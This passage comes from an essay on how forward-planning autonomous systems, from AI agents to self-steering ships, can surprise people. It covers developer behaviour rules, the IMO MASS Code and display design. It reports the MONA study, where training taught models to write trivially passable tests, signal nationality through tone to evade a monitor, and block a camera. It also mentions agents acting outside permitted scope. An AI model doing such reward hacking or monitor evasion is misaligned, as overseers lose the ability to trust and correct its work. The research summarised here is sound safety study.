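Agents can also puzzle people by planning ahead. A programmer might ask an agent to fix one function and find that it first renamed a variable in 40 files, because a later step depends on the new name. OpenAI tests for improper actions, so it presumably would not count a strange but useful step like this. Its results therefore don't measure how often planning ahead puzzles users.

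### What people infer from past answers

Users can rarely inspect how a language model works, so they judge it largely by what it has got right or wrong before. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model had done on one question and predicting how it would do on another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. People generalised in consistent ways that another program could learn to predict.

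More capable models did not always match people's expectations better. When mistakes had serious consequences, models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker models on the questions people chose to give them.

A more accurate model can expose its users to more errors if they trust it with harder questions. Suppose a weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly. People notice its mistakes and use it only for simple questions, where it is right 95 per cent of the time. A stronger model answers 80 per cent correctly and does so well on difficult questions that people trust it with everything. Its users see errors in 20 per cent of answers, compared with 5 per cent for users of the weak model.

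The models in that study are old, and they answered single questions. OpenAI's later results suggest that agents pose a similar problem. As with Waymo's updates, what people had learned about one version did not apply to the next. Someone who had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol to watch for actions outside the permitted scope would have been too suspicious of GPT-6 Astra in the same test. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra's successor, someone who trusted it as much as they had trusted GPT-6 Astra would have been too confident.

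### Written rules on expected behaviour

Developers have also begun to publish rules for how their models should behave, and several of these bear on surprise.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to keep a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. It allows them to reach unusual conclusions in discussion but asks for much more caution in acting on them. If a model's reasoning conflicts with values most people share, the model should take that as a sign that the reasoning may have gone wrong. Porathe gives similar advice to ship designers.

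OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its rules for how its models behave, in October 2026. The rules are now based on faithfulness to human intent, and a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of that intent. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions do not cover. Judgement may serve the user better in those situations, but it is harder to predict than a fixed instruction, even for someone who has read the rules.

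Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose an agent has to send a report by five o'clock but does not have access to a file it needs. Under Microsoft's draft, it must not get around the restriction, even if the report is late. Anthropic's wording suggests that the agent should act as a conventional employee would, which probably means asking someone for access. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the agent would have to judge what the user wanted, within the limits OpenAI has set. A user who knew which rules applied could most easily predict what the agent would do under Microsoft's draft.

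Rules like these restrict foresight only indirectly. A step whose benefit comes much later will often look unconventional when the agent takes it, so a strong preference for expected behaviour may rule it out. The rules also describe how the companies want models to behave, and tests such as OpenAI's show that models do not always follow them.

### Training with a shorter look-ahead

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried a more direct approach by limiting how far ahead training teaches a model to look. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn high rewards. Designers cannot always write a reward that captures what they want, so a program may learn to earn a high reward in a way they would reject, which is called "reward hacking". The researchers were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because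 each step can look harmless.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total reward, the same sum over H steps as in the ship example. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

r(1) + approval of the action

The overseer judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing its actual results. The program can still learn to take steps that help later, as long as the overseer can see why they would help.

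Ordinary training would teach the ship in that example to turn, because the later benefit outweighs the initial loss. Under MONA, an overseer who looked only as far ahead as the nearby officer would not foresee that benefit, so the ship would learn to keep its course. If the overseer knew about the distant conflict and approved of avoiding it, the ship would learn to turn.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

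| Setting | Intended behaviour | What ordinary training taught |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write thorough tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are correct but trivial to pass |
| Loan decisions | Remove the applicant's nationality from the text, then decide without it | Hint at nationality through the tone of the summary |
| Blocks and a camera | Push one block into a hole | Block the camera's view, then push in two blocks |

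The first two used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each. In the programming task, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA's did better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training would have something to improve, which makes the setting less natural.

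In the loan task, the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced this model's accuracy. The MONA model's accuracy barely changed, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

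The camera task comes closest to testing Porathe's argument, because the researchers changed how far ahead the program optimised while keeping the facts and rewards fixed. A program on a grid earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The task ends when a camera detects a block falling in. Blocking the camera takes extra steps, but even 20 of them would lose the program only 0.2 points, while pushing in a second block earns 1. Blocking the camera is never worthwhile for a program that looks only one step ahead. The program became more likely to block the camera as the researchers made it look further ahead.

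This shows that a longer look-ahead alone can produce behaviour that designers do not want. Nobody tried to predict what the program would do, so the result is not evidence that the behaviour would surprise people. The reward also did not match what the designers wanted, whereas Porathe's ship pursues the right goal. With a correct reward, the same longer look-ahead could have led to a better solution.

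A very short horizon worked best when the overseer's judgement was good. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the program needed to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the program did the task well without blocking the camera.

The approval must not depend on later outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated the approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and measuring how well it turned out. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the reward hacking returned.

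MONA does not prevent bad actions that earn a high reward in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It can also prevent good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, so they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

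An overseer's approval is also a weaker standard than predictability, because a person may approve of a clever step that they did not expect, like the grandmaster who admired AlphaZero's bishop move. The overseer and the bystander are usually different people, so an early turn that staff ashore approved of during training could still puzzle the officer on a nearby ship.

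## Design choices: humanlike behaviour, fixed rules or a visible plan

Designers can make a machine act as people already expect by giving it humanlike behaviour. They can also change what people expect, either with fixed rules that people can learn or with a visible plan that shows what the machine will do next. Porathe recommends some of each for autonomous ships, but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

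### Behaving like a competent navigator

The main argument for humanlike behaviour is that bystanders, including officers, fishing skippers and kayakers, can use the expectations they already have, without new training or equipment.

A ship that turns only when an officer would turn cannot use a three-hour forecast to turn earlier. This matters little when there is only one other ship to avoid, because turning later adds very little distance. It matters more when other traffic will later take up the sea room, or when avoiding one ship creates a conflict with the next.

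Even then, the machine can use its forecast to choose between actions that a competent officer might take. Suppose an officer who looks half an hour ahead scores turning at −1 and slowing down at −1.3. With β = 1, the officer would turn with probability 0.57 and slow down with probability 0.43. If the machine predicts that turning would lead to a second conflict, it can slow down instead, with a surprisal of only 1.2 bits. If the only good action is one that no officer would consider, the designer must decide how much benefit justifies a puzzling manoeuvre, for example by setting a penalty for surprise.

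Another objection is that competent people disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of officers would pass behind a fishing boat and 30 per cent would pass ahead of it, and each expects an autonomous ship to do what they would do. A ship that always passes behind will surprise 30 per cent of them. A ship that copies the full range of human behaviour, passing ahead 30 per cent of the time, will differ from the watching officer's choice in 42 per cent of encounters (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Designers who want predictability should therefore copy only the most common choice.

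The most common choice also depends on the place. Porathe reports that the ferries between Helsingborg in Sweden and Helsingør in Denmark usually keep out of the way, even though the rules often don't require it. A local officer expects this, but a visiting officer may expect the ferries to follow the rules.

Software that learns from local traffic may also copy bad habits. Suppose the rules require an autonomous ship to give way to a ferry, but the ferry habitually gives way too. Each may slow down to pass behind the other, leaving them still on course to collide. The data would also include plain mistakes, such as the *Adarte*'s series of small turns before the 1972 collision. Designers could copy only competent navigators, but someone would then have to decide which habits are competent. The natural standard is the collision regulations, and using them would bring the approach much closer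 to fixed rules.

People may also credit a humanlike ship with understanding it lacks, which would leave them less prepared for surprises even as those became rarer. Porathe warns about anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits and intentions to nonhuman things, which he calls a simple but faulty way to understand machines. If a ship handles a hundred ordinary crossings like a good officer, nearby crews may expect it to show an officer's judgement in an emergency too, such as when a kayaker waves a paddle for help.

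One reply is that officers can predict how a ship will steer without believing that it understands anything. Another is that designers can mark the ship as autonomous, as Porathe recommends. This marking partly conflicts with humanlike steering, because the steering encourages crews to treat the ship as an ordinary one and the marking reminds them that it isn't.

### A ship that always follows the rules

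Porathe argues that if mariners know that autonomous ships always follow the collision regulations, they can learn how these ships behave, whereas with crewed ships they must always watch for misunderstandings and violations. This contrast implies that people are harder to predict than a rule-following machine, which fits poorly with his advice to make software humanlike. A ship can follow both recommendations where good officers keep to the rules, but not where local custom departs from them.

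A fixed rule can keep the machine's look-ahead from affecting its choice of action. If the rule ties the action to facts observable from both ships, such as which ship has the other on its starboard side, an officer can predict the action from those facts alone, even if the machine has calculated hours ahead.

However, the turn that worries Porathe could happen hours before the crossing rules apply, so an autonomous ship could make it without breaking any rule. Preventing this would take an extra rule, such as requiring the ship to announce its new route before any large turn within radar range of another vessel. Porathe's 2019 paper does not propose such a rule.

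The rules also leave a lot open once there is a risk of collision. Under Rule 2, navigators must take the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", which the rule does not define, and may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Porathe points out that navigators have to judge how long to follow the rules and when to do whatever will prevent a collision. Nobody can therefore specify in advance when following the rules will require departing from them.

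Misjudging visibility can also change what a ship is supposed to do. The stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course does not apply when ships cannot see each other in fog, but the rules set no distance below which visibility counts as restricted. An autonomous ship may also have infrared cameras that detect vessels a person cannot see.

Suppose such a ship is in clear air and detects another vessel inside a fog bank. If its software treats the infrared image as a sighting, it may hold its course as the stand-on vessel. The officer in the fog has only a radar echo and expects both ships to act, so the ship's behaviour may be surprising for a reason unrelated to foresight. Porathe suggests that the autonomous ship could compare its radar and camera images, since fog probably hides any vessel that appears only on radar. He acknowledges that following the rules will not make the ship fully predictable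 if software and people judge visibility differently.

### Putting numbers on "early"

A programmer has to turn "early and substantial action" into distances, times and angles. Porathe suggests estimating these from AIS ship-tracking data for each area where an autonomous ship will operate. The method would work roughly like this:

1. Collect a large number of ship tracks from the area.
2. Measure how close navigators normally let other ships come. This gives the size of a "safety zone" around each ship, which tends to be larger on the open sea than in narrow waters.
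3. Use the zone to set a distance beyond which an action counts as early, and use the turns that ships actually make to decide what counts as substantial.
4. Adjust the limits for how busy the area is at the time.

Distance alone would be a poor measure of "early" because ships approach each other at different speeds. Two ships closing at 30 knots cover two miles in four minutes, but a ship overtaking another with a speed advantage of four knots needs half an hour to close the same gap. The tracks show what ships did but not why, and they leave out small boats that do not broadcast their position.

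An alternative is to write numbers into the regulations themselves. Programmers would know what to aim for, regulators could test software against a clear limit, and officers could learn the same figures. Porathe rejects this for three reasons:

- The text would be very long and still fail to cover every situation.
- Courts need general wording so that they can judge whether a navigator showed good seamanship or negligence in a particular case.
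- Ships' capabilities and crews' training change over time, so rules need general wording to remain valid.

His slides on the safety of autonomous shipping list "localized machine-readable COLREGS" among the tools he recommends, so his objection to universal numbers in the law does not extend to local numbers for software.

These are good reasons to keep the law general, but precise software does not necessarily help bystanders. Suppose one company's ships give way at six miles and another's at four. Each ship is consistent, but an officer who doesn't know which software a ship uses cannot tell when it will give way. Companies would have to agree on the distances or publish them. A port or coastal authority could publish a single set of distances for autonomous ships in its waters, which local crews could learn, without changing anyone else's duties.

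Porathe also thinks it would probably help if the software kept learning throughout its life, as a junior officer does. But he doubts the IMO would accept software that it had not certified to behave in a predetermined way. Continual learning would also make a ship harder for other crews to predict, just as software updates made Waymo's cars harder to predict.

Two autonomous ships could avoid each other by negotiating electronically. Porathe compares this to TCAS, the system that lets two airliners on a collision course coordinate which one climbs and which descends. He would keep the collision regulations for encounters with crewed vessels. But the crew of a nearby ship may see two autonomous ships carry out an agreement without knowing it exists. If the two ships agree to pass on the unusual side, they could surprise that crew more than if they had followed the ordinary rules.

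Rules about where and when ships may sail can avoid some of these problems. Porathe suggests giving autonomous ships their own fairways or sailing times. They would then meet fewer crewed ships and so surprise fewer people, but they would have less freedom to choose the best route.

### Showing the plan

Porathe's proposals for making a ship's plan visible start with a purple identification light that would be visible from all directions. Ships do not use purple for anything else. The letter "A" would also appear beside the ship's symbol on other vessels' electronic charts or radar screens. Marking the ship helps an officer decide which mental model to use, but does not show where the ship will turn. It may also change how other people steer, as the Portuguese experiment tentatively suggested.

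A ship can give others more information by broadcasting its next few waypoints by AIS, so that vessels within radio range can display its intended track. Much of this information already exists, because large ships must prepare a voyage plan from port to port. IMO (2026) expects new regulations in 2028 to let ships use VDES, a more advanced version of AIS. VDES can carry more data and authenticates messages to reduce the risk of someone broadcasting a false position.

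In Porathe's example, a shared route lets the officer see the turn on the screen before it happens, without having to know about the distant conflict or work out its consequences.

In 2014, a project called ACCSEAS tested the idea in a simulator with 11 professionals from Britain, Sweden and Denmark. They included ships' officers, pilots, harbour masters and operators of vessel traffic services, which monitor shipping from the shore. All had experience of complex traffic in the Humber Estuary, where the simulation was set. Porathe, who co-wrote the original report, says their feedback on the benefits of showing intentions was positive overall. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people can like a display without predicting other ships any better, and his summary gives no measure of how well the participants predicted.

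Porathe also proposes a live chart that other ships and coastal authorities could open online. It would show the autonomous ship's estimate of its own position, the vessels it has detected and its planned route. This could reveal mistakes that sharing the route alone would not. For example, a skipper whose boat is missing from the chart would know that the ship may not have detected it, and could keep clear.

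Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, make a similar recommendation for machines in general. They want displays to help people notice when a machine's model of the world is wrong, even if the machine cannot detect the error. This is one of 14 design guidelines that they drew from a review of 120 articles and revised after feedback from groups of eight and 13 practitioners. In other guidelines, they advise designers to make the machine's future actions reasonably predictable and to show when it will change mode. They say the guidelines still need testing in practice.

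A visible plan can also surprise people if the ship does not keep to it. An officer who has steered to suit the displayed track may be worse off when the ship leaves it than one who never saw it. Designers could reduce this problem by making the ship keep to the next twenty minutes of its displayed route, except in an emergency, and marking the rest as provisional.

The 1972 collision shows how the proposals differ. Humanlike behaviour would not have prevented it, because people were steering both ships. Knowing the rules was not enough either, because the *Adarte*'s pilot had misread the ferry's intentions. A shared route would have shown him where the ferry was going. However, Porathe chose this accident to illustrate the importance of intentions, so it does not show how often a shared route would help.

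### How much information to show

More information does not always make a display easier to understand. Woods and Sarter distinguish having data on a screen from being able to extract its meaning without much effort. They set three criteria for cockpit displays, which also suit a ship's shared route:

- **Changes:** The display should draw attention to events and transitions. A ship's new track could stand out from its previous one.
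- **The future:** The track could show when and where the ship will come closest to the officer's own vessel.
- **Readable at a glance:** People should be able to notice something abnormal without reading and combining separate figures. A line on a chart does this better than a list of waypoints.

Woods and Sarter also warn against signalling every action. They thought that playing a sound whenever an aircraft's stabilizer moves might give pilots too much information. The British regulator had made a similar complaint before the Nagoya accident. Woods and Sarter would rather alert pilots when the automation is struggling or doing something extreme.

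Shared routes could easily produce too many signals. If ten autonomous ships nearby each revise their route every ten minutes, an officer receives 60 changes an hour, most of which will not matter. The display could show all the tracks but draw attention to a change only if it brings a ship within, say, two miles of the officer's own. This follows another guideline from Jalaeian and colleagues, to interrupt people as little as possible because a misleading interruption can make their decisions worse.

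Extra information is also most burdensome when people have the least time for it. As a situation becomes more difficult or fast-moving, people have to process more information to cope with it, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. If the display also takes effort to use, that work increases at the same time.

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues deal with this problem by dividing the information on their display into layers. The display is for people who supervise an autonomous ship, not for bystanders.

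| Layer | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, the next course and speed, and whether the ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | Which other ships influenced the decision, what kind of encounter each one is, and where the supervised ship has room to manoeuvre |
| Information | All the vessels it has detected, and the condition of its sensors |

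The researchers' displays show the decision first because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the ship will avoid a collision. The reasons and raw information come after that. The researchers warn that showing everything at once would probably overload people. They also prepared 70 traffic situations for an experiment, and two navigators reviewed the displays using five of them. The paper gives no experimental results.

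An 18-minute track would be too short to explain Porathe's turn. A three-hour track would be ten times as long, and the ship that caused the turn would probably be off the radar screen. A short message giving the place and time of the expected conflict might explain the turn better than a larger chart.

### Letting people preview the consequences

A display can also help people look further ahead themselves. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that carry out long tasks. An agent often asks its user to approve one step at a time, and the user has to imagine what will follow. Under the proposal, the agent would first simulate several possible futures and show them to the user.

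Their example is an agent booking a trip. It recommends a cheap flight with a one-hour connection, which the user might approve without noticing the risk. A preview shows that this option has a 30 per cent risk of delay, while a later flight avoids the risk for $50 more. It also shows a flight to a different airport, which the user had not considered.

The preview increases the number of steps the person can look ahead (h in the notation used for ships) without reducing the number the machine can look ahead (H). Staff in a control centre could use a preview to compare turning now, turning in an hour and keeping course. Wärtsilä's decision aid has a similar function.

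He and Lim discuss several trade-offs. A longer preview reveals more consequences but is less certain. Showing more alternatives gives people more choice, but also more to compare. More detail can take longer to produce. A language model may also invent events or leave out important ones when it simulates the future. Ships would have a similar problem, because long-range position forecasts are often wrong. He and Lim's paper does not test the proposal experimentally. The proposal would mainly help operators, because an officer on another ship has no say in which option the machine chooses.

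### People without a display

The people most at risk from an autonomous ship may be the least able to see its plan. The international convention that requires ships to carry AIS applies to international voyages by passenger ships and by other ships of at least 500 gross tonnage. Kayaks and many fishing and leisure boats fall outside it. Their crews could open Porathe's live chart on a phone only if they had a signal and a free hand.

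A ship's slight turn ten miles away hardly matters to a kayaker, but an unexpected turn nearby could be dangerous. An autonomous ship could plan as far ahead as it can when every vessel close enough to be affected can receive its route, and manoeuvre more conventionally when small boats are nearby. It would keep much of the benefit of looking ahead on the open sea, but it would have to detect the small boats.

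### What the 2026 code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, and governments can apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026.

The code largely follows Porathe's preference for general rules. Autonomous ships should comply with the existing collision regulations and have no privileges over conventional ships. They should change course or speed in a "timely" way, which the code does not define in miles or minutes. Their navigation systems should predict future situations, and an avoiding action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk. The code does not specify how many minutes or hours ahead the systems should look.

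Under the requirements for human oversight, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whether on board or ashore. The crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise the system and override it. They should also have enough time and information to take over.

The master should approve any change that the navigation system makes to the voyage plan. The system should also stay within set limits of the planned route and alert the master if conditions require it to deviate. The master would therefore probably know about a large detour to avoid a conflict hours away. This could prevent the detour from surprising the ship's operators, but it would not help an officer on another vessel.

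The code's transparency provisions have the same limitation. Under them, software should be explainable so that "relevant personnel" understand it. The three main parts of the code do not explicitly require a ship to be predictable to other vessels, show an identification light or broadcast its intended route. One of the code's objectives is for all ships to coexist safely without impeding one another, which could support such requirements later.

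There is a similar gap when a ship can no longer operate within its approved limits. It should then enter a "fallback state" that its designers planned in advance. The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators, but this provision does not mention nearby ships. Their crews could be surprised to see it stop, for example, although the ordinary signals for a ship that cannot manoeuvre would still apply.

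Under the code, ships should keep detailed records of their operations, including automated decisions, for at least 30 days, and give them to investigators on request. These records could make surprises easier to explain afterwards, for example by showing what caused a turn that puzzled a nearby officer.

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and expects it to enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), several delegations thought this was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but acknowledged that it might have to reconsider.

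Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to learn how the voluntary code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the committee postponed both the design and a template for reporting results to its December 2026 session. If the template included a section for nearby crews to report manoeuvres they had not expected, it could provide evidence on bystanders that operators' reports would miss.
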